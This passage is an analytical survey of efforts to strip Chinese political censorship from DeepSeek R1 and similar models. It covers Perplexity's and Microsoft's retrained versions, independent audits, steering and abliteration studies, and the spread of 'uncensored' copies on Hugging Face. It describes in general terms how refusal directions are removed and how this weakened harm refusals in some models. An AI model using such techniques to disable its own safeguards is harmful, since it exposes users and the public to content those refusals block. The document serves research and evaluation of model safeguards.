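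Perplexity then needed a good answer to each prompt, along with the reasoning that led to it. Training R1 on answers alone might have weakened the reasoning that made it valuable, or left it still reasoning its way to the Chinese government's position. Perplexity reported that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts of the project. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the answers as factual, with reasoning that imitated R1's usual style. Perplexity didn't disclose the source of the answers, which may have been its staff, another company's model, or R1 itself with some form of correction.

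Perplexity's last step was ordinary fine-tuning on its 40,000 examples, using NeMo 2.0, a training program from Nvidia. Lin's abliterated Qwen2 had stopped refusing but repeated the Chinese state's position on Xinjiang. Fine-tuning can in principle replace such answers as well as refusals, because the examples give the model different answers to learn from.

Perplexity tested the result on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and LLM judges assessed how likely each model was to evade the question or give an overly sanitised reply. Unlike a search for refusal phrases, this could catch at least some state-aligned answers. According to Perplexity's chart, as reported by DeepLearning.AI, the judges rated all of R1 1776's answers as uncensored, while the original R1 had censored about 85%. DeepSeek's V3, the general-purpose model released a month before R1, censored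 about 73%. The figure was 5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% for o3-mini and zero for GPT-4o.

A score of 100% on a test that the developer wrote itself, probably from the same list of topics as the training data, is evidence only that the training worked on the topics it covered. Such rates also depend heavily on the choice of questions and on what counts as censorship. *R1dacted* (2025), an independent audit, tested V3 on 10,030 questions selected because R1 censored them, and V3 censored only about 13%. A judge looking for evasion may also miss a frank answer that is wrong.

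Perplexity also compared the two models' reasoning. On three of the four benchmarks it named, covering general knowledge, reading and mathematics, the scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, the score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%. The competition has 30 problems, so the difference is about a third of one problem. Perplexity concluded that the training had no effect on R1's core reasoning. All four benchmarks are in English, though the training data was in several languages.

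Perplexity released the model's weights, some charts and a short description of the method, but not the training prompts and answers or a technical report. A user named Jefeng asked for the data in *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?*, a post on the model's page at the model hub Hugging Face. Without the data, outsiders can put questions to the finished model but cannot check what Perplexity taught it about topics such as the legal status of Taiwan.

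Perplexity didn't report testing whether R1 1776 refused harmful requests, either. This omission mattered because Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that even fine-tuning on harmless instructions can make a model more likely to fulfil harmful requests. A competitor published the first figures on R1 1776's refusals of such requests.

### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft released its version, MAI-DS-R1, two months later. On 17 April, GitHub (2025), which Microsoft owns, announced that developers could try the model on its site and described it as giving "access to previously restricted information". Microsoft also published the weights. It trained the model to answer more political questions and, at the same time, fewer harmful ones.

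Microsoft trained *MAI-DS-R1* on two sets of examples, according to the model's catalogue entry. It put together about 350,000 examples in several languages on topics where people had reported bias, nearly nine times as many as Perplexity had used. It added 110,000 examples on safety and on when to decline a request, taken from Tulu 3, a public collection of training data. Qi and colleagues had partly succeeded with much the same remedy, but Microsoft applied it on a far larger scale and to a model that was already weak at refusing harmful requests.

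Microsoft then used R1 itself to write the reasoning and the final answer for every prompt in both sets. Microsoft doesn't explain how it got frank political answers from a model that blocked most questions on these topics. It may have changed the instructions, or generated many answers and kept the good ones. If R1 supplied the content, the model must already have contained much of the information missing from its usual answers. That fits Bau Lab's finding that R1 could produce details of the Tiananmen events under altered conditions.

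Microsoft tested R1, R1 1776 and its own model on political questions and harmful requests. The political test used about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 blocked. Microsoft measured how many prompts each model answered. It also scored the answers from 0 to 4 for satisfaction, meaning how well they addressed the question, so that a model couldn't pass by talking about something else. The harm test used 320 requests from HarmBench, a public test whose subjects include cybercrime, chemical and biological threats, misinformation and copyright.

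| Microsoft's measure | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked-topic prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Satisfaction with those answers (0–4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled in the answer | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful content in the reasoning | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
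| School mathematics in Chinese (MGSM) | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench, capped length) | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |

The two derivatives answered almost the same share of prompts. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is about seven prompts in 3,300. Microsoft's own summary mistakenly says that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked 99.3% of samples", when it answered them. The gap in satisfaction is much wider, and Microsoft suggests that its model's answers were more relevant. But Microsoft designed both the test and the training data, and a model can be expected to do well on questions resembling those it learned from. Satisfaction measures relevance, so neither figure for the political prompts establishes that the answers were true.

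Perplexity's training seems to have done little general damage to R1's harm refusals, a question the company had left open. Out of 320 harmful requests, the original R1 fulfilled about 141 and R1 1776 about 154, a difference that could easily be chance, and R1 1776's reasoning contained less harmful content. But there may have been little to damage, since the original model already fulfilled 44% of the requests. The largest rise in any sizeable category was in misinformation, from 50% to 65%. The category contains few requests, so the rise may not mean much, although one might expect a model trained to speak freely about politics to refuse less there.

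MAI-DS-R1 fulfilled about 67 harmful requests, or one in five, less than half as many as the original. Judging by the category scores, just over half of the reduction came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which is not a serious danger. Compliance with those requests fell from 75% to 26%. It also fell from 36% to 14% for chemical and biological threats and from 52% to 39% for cybercrime. Microsoft therefore made R1 more open about politics and more careful about harm in a single round of training, which is good evidence that a developer can change the two separately.

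The retrained models still reasoned well, with one exception. R1 1776 lost more than eight points on school mathematics problems in Chinese, while its score on the same kind of problem in English barely changed. Perplexity's benchmarks could not have revealed this loss. Microsoft's model, MAI-DS-R1, had no such loss. It gained ten points on one programming test, possibly because Microsoft capped the length of the answers and the retrained model reasoned more briefly. On a second set of programming problems, it scored 69.2%, compared with 70.0% for the original R1.

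Microsoft warned in its download notes that the model might keep biases from R1 and could still invent facts. It also warned that the model's answers about Chinese politics might break local laws, so anyone offering it to the public would have to check. For customers who used the model through Microsoft's cloud, a filter screened prompts and answers for harmful content by default.

### Multiverse Computing's smaller R1

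Both derivatives kept all 671 billion of R1's weights, so they were as expensive to run as the original. Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that sells compressed models, tried to address both the cost and the censorship. It announced DeepSeek R1 Slim in *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* on 19 November 2025, and argued that R1's evasions made it unsuitable for journalism, research or any other work that needs complete information.

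The compression relies on tensor networks, a tool from quantum physics for writing a large table of numbers as a combination of smaller ones. In the simplest case, the software replaces a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights with two tables, 1,000 by 100 and 100 by 1,000. Their product is close to the original table, but they contain 200,000 numbers instead of a million. This works well if the discarded detail contributed little to the model's behaviour. Multiverse reports removing more than 300 billion weights this way. It describes this as halving the memory needed, although 300 billion is 45% of R1's total.

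Multiverse also says it located the weights that stored the political restrictions and removed them. This would be a third way of removing censorship, besides retraining the model on new answers and deleting a refusal direction, but the evidence for it is thin. After compressing the model, Multiverse trained it further to restore lost accuracy, a step it calls "healing", and it hasn't published the training data. If that data contained frank answers about Chinese politics, the healing alone might have removed the censorship, as fine-tuning did for R1 1776. Multiverse promises in its announcement that every step is documented and reproducible for independent review, but the compression technology is proprietary.

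Multiverse also gives few test results. It names six benchmarks of knowledge, language and mathematics and reports "minimal accuracy loss", but gives no scores. For the political questions, it shows example answers and mentions extensive tests. Fleahunter's summary of press coverage, *Researchers Modify DeepSeek R1 AI Model to Remove Censorship and Reduce Size*, adds that the questions covered subjects such as the Tiananmen killings and the memes that compare Xi Jinping to Winnie the Pooh, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the answers. According to the summary, Multiverse found the answers about as factual as those of Western models.

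Multiverse says the process left R1's safety behaviour unchanged, but again gives no measurement. That would be surprising, because removing nearly half of a model's weights and retraining it can each change what it refuses. Even with unchanged safety behaviour, the model would fulfil 44% of the requests in Microsoft's test, as R1 did. Multiverse offered the model through its own interface and Amazon's marketplace, so customers could question it but could not examine its weights.

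### Another slant instead?

Within days of the first release, critics objected that Perplexity had only replaced one political bias with another. *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025), a blog post from 20 February, calls the project political posturing and reads the "1776" in the model's name, the year of the American Declaration of Independence, as nationalist. On the model's Hugging Face page, the user c0rnP1ex posted *Report*, which accused Perplexity of disguising anti-China propaganda as "ideological education" and asked the community to reject the model. The replies were mostly insults, but some were worth reading.

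Fine-tuning trains a model towards particular answers rather than simply removing an opinion. Somebody chose those answers for R1 1776, and Perplexity did not disclose who or on what basis. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses R1 as a case study and concludes that R1 has no neutral core, though its censorship can be changed. The same network can follow different norms, depending on how people train it. On that view, R1 1776 has norms of its own rather than being neutral.

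How much this matters depends on the question. It is a fact that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, so a model that reports the killings has not adopted an American slant. But Taiwan's proper status is a political dispute, and the choice of sources and wording can easily favour one side. Perplexity's examples suggest that its 300 topics included both kinds of question.

The companies mainly replied that their versions are factual. Perplexity describes R1 1776 as "unbiased, accurate, and factual", and chose the name to refer to freedom of information, according to eWeek. Multiverse Computing cites "technical neutrality" and says it wants to respect different legal and cultural frameworks. It set up an ethics committee to review the work and calls the committee independent, although some members are its own staff. Microsoft avoided the argument by claiming less. It wrote about filling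 in information gaps and never described the result as unbiased.

None of the three companies published a test that could settle the matter. Such a test might compare the altered model's answers on disputed questions with a range of published positions, or ask people with different politics to rate them. The companies tested for evasion and relevance, and a model that answered every question with fluent American talking points could do very well on both. In *Perplexity claims to have purged Chinese censorship and propaganda*, the journalist Jon Keegan raised the opposite worry, that the official Chinese perspective might survive on subjects Perplexity hadn't thought to check.

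A second user in the Hugging Face thread made a better defence of R1 1776 than Perplexity did. This user conceded that Western models have biases too, partly because so much of the internet is in English. But the user argued that Chinese law obliges developers to take a particular line and can punish those who don't, whereas Western bias is usually an accident of the data or a developer's free choice. c0rnP1ex replied that platform rules and research funding push Western models in a similar way, and that China at least states its requirements openly, while developers of "uncensored" models don't disclose their models' leanings. By this point the two agreed that developers should document their data. The complaint is strongest when it is about missing documentation, because it then holds even if every answer in Perplexity's training set was accurate.

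### What became of them

R1 1776 remained in commercial use for some months. UiPath's *Release notes* (2025) still listed it in July 2025 among the Perplexity models that the automation company's customers could build on. By late 2026 it had largely disappeared from paid services. OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers with companies hosting models, shows no price or host on its *Perplexity* page for the model. BazaarLink, a reseller, lists Perplexity's R1 1776 as retired on 1 May 2026, though Perplexity's own date may differ. Perplexity kept selling a search service that runs on R1.

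While R1 1776 was on sale, customers may not have been getting the model Perplexity advertised. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that a quantised copy of a smaller, 70-billion-weight version still refused political questions that the full-precision copy answered. It also reports that a Perplexity engineer confirmed the company's paid interface served the quantised copy.

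Microsoft's version, MAI-DS-R1, did not last as long. Its training data dates from no later than March 2025, and Microsoft had no plans to add to it (Microsoft, 2025). According to OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI* page, nobody has hosted the model there since 12 December 2025. Microsoft retired it from its own cloud on 27 February 2026 and recommended "any DeepSeek model" in its catalogue as a replacement. Customers who had chosen MAI-DS-R1 because it was frank about China could therefore end up with a model that still had DeepSeek's political training. In June 2026, Microsoft introduced its own reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, and emphasised that it had not trained the model on the outputs of other companies' models (Microsoft AI, *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, 2026).

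The models' age probably explains most of this. Retraining removes the censorship from only one version of a model, and DeepSeek kept releasing better ones, each with its own political training. A company that wants an uncensored copy of the latest model has to retrain each new release. Anyone who downloaded R1 1776 or MAI-DS-R1 can keep using it, but its knowledge, like R1's, stops at about the middle of 2024.

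Multiverse has continued this work with newer models. On 15 September 2026 it released a rebuilt version of its main coding model, with 438 billion weights. In its announcement, *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data*, the company said it had removed the political refusals the model inherited from its base.

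## 2025: tests of whether the censorship was gone and harm refusals stayed

The companies that retrained R1 tested their own work, mostly on questions they had chosen. During 2025, university researchers measured R1's censorship independently, and two groups checked whether R1 1776 was still censored. Others asked whether it is possible to remove political censorship from a model without weakening its harm refusals.

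### What the original R1 censored

Before testing R1, *R1dacted* examined a public collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's o3-mini refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting, so refusing them was not necessarily political censorship.

They therefore built their own set of questions, using topics from China Digital Times, a news organisation that archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They collected questions on those topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, dropped any that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful, and kept only those that R1 censored. This left 10,030 questions in English.

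Only 2.7% of R1's answers to these questions were explicit refusals. The other 97.3% were state-aligned, such as a statement that Taiwan has always been an inalienable part of China. In both cases, R1 opened and immediately closed the section where it normally reasons, then gave its answer.

The researchers kept only questions that R1 censored, so this set can't show how often R1 censors. A second test comes closer, because the researchers used all 30 new questions that GPT-4.1 wrote for each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was two in three, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign that ended in famine. But R1 showed no sign of censorship when it summarised or translated texts on the same subjects, including nearly 2,000 articles deleted in China, so direct questions seem to trigger the censorship.

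The researchers also translated the 10,030 questions. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The English figure is 100% by construction, so it can't be compared with the others. The lower rates in Korean and Farsi suggest that DeepSeek trained the behaviour mainly in Chinese and English and that it only partly carried over to other languages. Machine translation may also have made some questions less pointed.

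### Whether smaller models inherit it

DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. *R1dacted* tested these models on its 10,030 questions and found that between 0.15% and 0.30% of the answers were censored, mostly on Tiananmen.

Distillation can pass censorship on. The same researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary training examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. Ten such answers made the model censor 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and thirty raised this to 95.5%. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly fell, but the censorship spread to other political topics. Because so few examples were enough, the test suggests that DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples contained few censored answers.

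Two other studies found heavy censorship in the same family of models. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, tested three of the distilled Qwen models on 1,455 politically sensitive prompts and found explicit refusals in 25% to 44% of the answers. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* found that the largest distilled model, with 70 billion weights, refused a wide range of Chinese political topics that the Llama model it was built on would discuss. *R1dacted* reported the lowest rate of all, 0.15%, for that model.

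The choice of prompts explains some of this. Cyberey and Evans took most of theirs from what appears to be the collection that *R1dacted* had rejected for having too many harmful requests. But the models they tested refused the political prompts more often than plainly harmful ones, so the harmful requests can't be the whole explanation. The prompt format may also matter. DeepSeek had noticed that its models sometimes skip their reasoning, and recommended a format that prevents this. A team that used it would probably see much less censorship than one that didn't. Nobody has run both tests under the same conditions, so it is still unclear how much censorship the distilled models inherited.

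### What R1 reasons and what it says

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared R1's reasoning with its final answers. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's own API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive. Their results therefore reflect both the model's weights and any filters DeepSeek was running.

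R1 gave no answer on 12 topics (1.9%). For four of them, the interface returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which must have come from a service-layer filter, since a model's weights don't produce server errors. On another 72 topics (11%), R1's reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. This never happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal. It happened more often with particular events than with general issues, and most of the affected answers concerned criticism of the government or calls for collective action.

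These rates are far below those in *R1dacted*. *R1dacted* found near-total censorship in the full R1 and almost none in the distilled models, which contradicts Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that it found more censorship because it tested distilled models. A better explanation is that Qiu and colleagues used a keyword test, which an answer calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China passes because it contains the word "Taiwan". Asking for a comment may also trigger less censorship than asking a direct question. R1 did reason about every topic for which it returned an answer, unlike in the censored answers that *R1dacted* collected.

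Qiu and colleagues also tried to estimate what R1 would have said without suppression. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek's V3 model and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. R1's real answers used words such as "government", "law" and "oversight" less often than V3's replies did. They more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

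This comparison is much weaker evidence than the count of dropped topics. The words most often missing from R1's answers include "review", "dimension" and "objective", which V3 might use if it treated the reasoning as a text to assess. The similarity measure also missed known cases, since R1's answers on historical issues closely resembled the expected ones even though about a quarter of those topics had already shown censorship.

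### Whether R1 1776 was clean

*R1dacted* put all 10,030 of its questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's paid interface and found no censored answers. This is better evidence than Perplexity's own test because its question set was about ten times as large and Perplexity had no part in choosing it.

They also tested whether the new answers were true, which neither Perplexity nor Microsoft had done. For 600 of the questions, they compared R1 1776's answer with one they got from the original R1 by bypassing its censorship. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58% of cases and o3 did so in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false.

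The judges ranked pairs of answers, so these figures don't measure how often either model was wrong. But they suggest that Perplexity's retraining made R1 somewhat less accurate on the subjects it was meant to fix. The researchers also found that the original R1's answers were usually closer to o3-mini's, and took this as a sign that R1 1776 might be biased. That is less convincing, because o3-mini isn't a neutral standard.

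*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* describes a method that searches for the topics a model refuses to discuss, because a fixed list of questions can only find censorship on subjects that somebody thought to include. The search starts with the phrase "a sensitive topic". The researchers write the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues with a list of topics it avoids. A program removes duplicates. The model might list topics that it would actually discuss, so each one is tested. The model writes six requests about the topic and then tries to answer them, and the topic counts as forbidden if the model refuses at least half. Each confirmed topic becomes the starting point for another list.

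The researchers checked the crawler on Tulu 3, a model whose developers have published their safety training data. The crawler found 83% of the 36 topics that Tulu 3 had learned to refuse, slightly more than the 77% found by asking the model directly. With DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model, however, asking directly found none of the political topics that the crawler found.

The crawler found that a copy of the 70-billion-weight R1 1776 quantised to 8 bits per weight refused ten groups of political topics, including Taiwan, human rights and China's political system. It found none that the full-precision copy refused. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the quantised copy replied with an apology, without reasoning first, as DeepSeek's own models do.

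Rounding may explain this, though the researchers didn't test the idea. Eight bits can represent only 256 values. If those values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, they are about 0.008 apart. Suppose Perplexity's training moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.502. Both numbers round to the same stored value, so quantising erases the change. If much of the retraining made changes this small, the quantised copy would be closer to DeepSeek's model than to Perplexity's.

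Perplexity had stopped serving the censored copy to customers by 8 April 2025, seven weeks after the release. *R1dacted* appeared in May and probably tested the interface after the fix, which would explain why it found no censorship there.

The crawler also found that the quantised R1 1776 still refused most harmful subjects, including weapons, fraud and self-harm, and refused less often on only a few, such as academic dishonesty. But political refusals had come back in this copy, so its harm refusals may have come back with them. Microsoft's comparison is better evidence about the full-precision model, which refused harmful requests about as often as R1 did. R1 itself refused few of them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on the model, put its rate of unsafe answers above 20% without outside filters and around 10% with them.

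### Why counting apologies fails

A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would have missed about 97% of R1's 10,030 censored answers. Such searches work even less well on newer models. In a small test in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), two Qwen3.5 models refused none of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, but an LLM judge gave both the maximum score on a five-point scale of how closely their answers followed the Party's line.

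*Refusal Steering*, published in December 2025, replaces the phrase search with a score between −1 and 1. Its three authors work for Multiverse Computing, which made DeepSeek R1 Slim, so they have a commercial interest in showing that a company can remove censorship cleanly. They had an LLM judge classify answers using written guidelines that describe twelve kinds of refusal, including misinformation, extreme vagueness and pretended ignorance. One sample answer in the guidelines responds to a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 by describing New Year lanterns, dancers and dumplings, without mentioning the protests.

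For each prompt, the model being tested writes several answers. The judge gives an answer $z=+1$ if it is a refusal of any kind and $z=-1$ if it is a real attempt to respond. The score is a weighted average,

$$c = \sum_k w_k z_k,$$

in which the weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and are larger for answers that the model itself found more probable. To calculate them, the researchers take the average probability that the model gave to each word fragment in an answer, and divide it by the total for all the answers.

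Suppose a model gives three answers to a question about 1989, with average probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Dividing each by their sum, 2, gives weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The table compares the judge with a phrase search that counts every answer without an apology as a real response.

| Invented answer | Weight | LLM judge | Phrase search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't discuss this." | 0.4 | +1 | +1 |
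| The government restored order, and the country has prospered since. | 0.3 | +1 | −1 |
| Soldiers opened fire on protesters and killed many of them. | 0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| **Score** | | **+0.4** | **−0.2** |

The paper counts a prompt as refused if its score is above zero. The state-aligned answer is therefore the only reason the judge reports a refusal here and the phrase search does not.

The score probably reflects mainly how consistently the judge rates the same answer. According to the paper, the model generated its five answers by always choosing the most probable next fragment of text. That should produce practically the same answer each time, so the weights would have almost no effect. The guidelines also count moral lectures and heavily hedged answers as refusals, so a "refusal rate" based on this score covers much more than outright refusals.

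LLM judges also make mistakes in both directions. Frank found that they reported two to three times as much political evasion as human raters did, whereas Yang and colleagues' judges missed many state-aligned answers. Such scores are most useful for comparing a model before and after a change, using the same judge and prompts.

### Removing one kind of refusal and keeping the other

Microsoft had changed R1's political and harm refusals separately by training it on new examples of both. Steering is a harder test of whether the two can be separated, because it doesn't train the model on new answers. It can remove one kind of refusal without removing the other only if the model's internal activity already distinguishes them.

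Cyberey and Evans found signs of such a distinction in DeepSeek's distilled models. They compared how often the models refused with how often the models skipped their reasoning, which Cyberey and Evans call "thought suppression".

| Model size (billion weights) | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts, reasoning skipped | Political prompts refused | Political prompts, reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
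| 1.5 | 7% | 2% | 25% | 60% |
| 7 | 23% | 5% | 32% | 75% |
| 32 | 26% | 3% | 44% | 75% |

The models usually reasoned about a harmful request before refusing it, but they skipped the reasoning on most political prompts. They skipped it and answered without any refusal phrase on a third to 44% of the political prompts. Many of those answers followed the government's position.

Cyberey and Evans then measured a direction in the model's internal activity, separate from the refusal direction, that tracked whether it skipped its reasoning. When they steered the 7-billion-parameter model away from this direction, it began to reason again and gave information it had withheld, such as why the Tiananmen killings are a taboo subject in China.

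When asked about Taiwan, the model upheld the One China principle without steering. With moderate steering it acknowledged that the question was complex, and with strong steering it called Taiwan an independent nation. Whoever sets the steering strength is therefore also choosing a political position, and no setting obviously gives the model's unbiased view.

Skipped reasoning is also an imperfect sign of censorship. In a balanced sample from the 70-billion-weight model, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* found skipped reasoning in 96% of refusals, but about 40% of the answers with skipped reasoning were not refusals. When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three, including one about types of tea. So skipped reasoning mostly accompanies censorship and directly causes little of it. Cyberey and Evans used individual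 examples to show how steering affected political answers, which can't establish whether the model still refused harmful requests.

*Refusal Steering* did measure this, mainly on Qwen3-Next-80B, an Alibaba reasoning model with 80 billion weights. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts it refused with its activity on prompts it answered, and computed a direction from the difference. They gave clear cases more influence than doubtful ones and discounted differences that also occur among ordinary answers. As the model wrote, they shifted its activity slightly along this direction, towards answering. The table shows percentages before and after steering for this model and two smaller ones.

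| Test | Qwen 80B (reasoning) | Qwen 4B (reasoning) | Qwen 4B (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political prompts refused | 92.4 → 23.8 | 81.5 → 34.7 | 89.1 → 32.7 |
| Harmful prompts refused (JailbreakBench) | 99 → 99 | 98 → 78 | 99 → 55 |
| School mathematics | 96.7 → 96.1 | 95.0 → 95.1 | 93.4 → 93.6 |
| Programming | 95.7 → 93.9 | 87.2 → 86.6 | 73.8 → 73.2 |
| Following instructions | 88.5 → 88.5 | 85.8 → 88.0 | 83.9 → 83.4 |
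| Engineering questions | 76.9 → 67.7 | 66.8 → 66.2 | 61.6 → 61.2 |
| Health questions | 75.1 → 75.3 | 67.1 → 67.5 | 67.2 → 66.1 |
| Philosophy questions | 73.0 → 69.5 | 55.3 → 57.1 | 58.7 → 59.3 |

The large model appears to have lost most of its political censorship while keeping its harm refusals. Its political refusals fell by almost 70 percentage points, and it still refused 99 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts. The main drawback was a nine-point drop on engineering questions, which the paper doesn't explain.

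But this was the best of eight versions tried on the large model. The other seven refused between 81% and 92% of the harmful prompts, so most attempts to remove the political refusals weakened the harm refusals. The best of eight results on a 100-prompt test will probably look a little worse on new prompts. The smaller models lost far more of their harm refusals. The standard 4B model went from refusing 99 harmful prompts to refusing 55.

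The refusal rate on political prompts is also hard to interpret. The prompts come from the public collection that Cyberey and Evans used, and the Multiverse researchers accept that some could be harmful, for instance because they call for insurrection. They therefore considered a refusal rate of 30% to 40% reasonable. The steered model refused only 24%, so by that standard it may have answered some prompts it should have declined. If o3-mini's 83% is a better guide to how many of the prompts are harmful, the 30% to 40% target was much too low. The paper didn't test whether the new political answers were true.

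The researchers think the large model represents different kinds of refusal separately, while small models compress them into one. Their evidence fits this, but one large model and two small ones aren't enough to establish it, especially since the large one also has a different internal design.

Another of their experiments suggests that the two kinds still overlap in the large model. They steered it in the opposite direction, to make it refuse questions about world politics, and raised its refusals of those questions from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on ordinary requests. Raising them further, towards 100%, made it refuse most ordinary requests as well.

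### Do the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism?

Frank compared censorship with harm refusals in five models with up to about 9 billion weights. In each model, he measured the direction that separates politically sensitive prompts from neutral ones and the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then calculated the cosine between the two. In four of the models, including Qwen3-8B and a distilled DeepSeek model, the cosine never rose above 0.07, so the two directions were almost unrelated. The fifth, GLM-4-9B from the Chinese company Zhipu, had a cosine of 0.93 in its early layers with one set of political prompts but only 0.16 with a broader set.

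Such measurements need a lot of data. Frank's first estimate for another Chinese model, Yi, used eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and gave a cosine of 0.83. With 120 pairs, the cosine fell to 0.06.

Frank's directions separate prompts by subject, whether or not the model refuses them. A model can represent "this is about Tibet" and "this is about malware" in unrelated ways and still use the same mechanism to decline both. This finding therefore need not contradict the idea that small models merge the two kinds of refusal, or the shared core of refusal that Joad and colleagues found, although none of their directions was specifically about Chinese politics.

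Frank's second paper, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), supports this account by tracing how a model gets from recognising a subject to refusing it. In Qwen3-8B, signs that a prompt was politically sensitive appeared in the middle layers. A small component just after those layers reacted to the sensitive words and triggered several later components, which strengthened the tendency to refuse. Frank found a similar sequence for harmful requests in two American models. Because he traced the two kinds of refusal in different models, his results show that they can have a similar structure, but not that a single model uses the same components for both.

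Political refusal in Qwen3-8B was also narrow. The model refused all eight of Frank's prompts about Tiananmen but only one of the other 112 political prompts. A mechanism measured on such a model may mostly produce refusals to discuss Tiananmen.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, so political and harm refusals could overlap only partly. *Refusal Steering* gives a different argument against the single-direction account, which is that its steering direction involves a great many of the model's numbers. That doesn't contradict Arditi and colleagues, because a single direction can involve many numbers, just as the toy refusal direction (0.6, 0.8) involves two.

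These studies suggest that models detect political sensitivity and harm separately, but produce both kinds of refusal at least partly through the same step. If so, editing how a model detects political subjects could leave harm refusals intact, while editing the shared step would weaken both. This would explain why the eight versions of steering, which each isolated a slightly different direction, had such different side effects on the same model. It is still a hypothesis, because nobody has traced both kinds of refusal through the same large model.

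Editing how a model recognizes a subject carries its own risk, as Frank found when he deleted the political direction. He reports that three of his four models then answered accurately, but the change was small. Among 32 answers from those models, the accurate ones rose from 15 to 17 and the evasive ones fell from six to four. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but began to make things up. Across edits of different strengths, 39% of its answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1% were accurate. Deleting the harm-refusal direction from Qwen3-8B produced no wrong events, but the model still refused or evaded more than half of the political questions. In Qwen3-8B, the pattern that marks Tiananmen as forbidden seems to be entangled with the model's factual knowledge of the event.

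## 2025 and 2026: modified copies become routine on model hubs

Perplexity and Microsoft needed staff, servers and tens or hundreds of thousands of example answers to retrain R1. Most altered models come from individuals and small groups with far fewer resources, who edit the weights, usually by abliteration, and upload the result to Hugging Face. A volunteer who abliterates a Qwen model generally wants it to refuse nothing, a broader aim than the two companies' goal of getting frank answers about China.

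Leonard Lin, an experienced developer, abliterated Qwen2 over a weekend in June 2024, within days of its release. By 2026 the job took little skill. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes a program that automates the whole edit and can finish in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this used to be work for a senior employee at a leading AI lab, and that a $400 laptop is now enough. A laptop like that can hold only a small model, but modified versions of larger models can also appear soon after release. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that a Californian startup called Abliteration launched a version without many of the usual safeguards on August 31.

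### How many copies there are

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) provides the most thorough count. It searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for 18 terms, such as "uncensored", and excluded image generators and other models that don't write text. On 9 September 2025, this left 8,608 repositories (the pages where the hub stores a model's files) from 1,303 accounts.

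The number is approximate. The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which also appear on models that have not been uncensored, and the search would have missed altered copies whose names contained none of the terms. Many repositories also hold the same model in different forms. One account had 1,593 repositories, and some of the busiest accounts seem mainly to convert other people's models into quantised copies. More than half of the repositories contained files in a format designed for home computers.

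Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads of the altered copies, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The total leaves out about a tenth of the copies, which had no download figure. The copies made up roughly 0.4% of the two million models on the hub. Five accounts supplied 61% of the downloads, and twenty supplied 86%. Download counts don't measure the number of users, because someone who rents a new cloud machine each week may download the same model every time.

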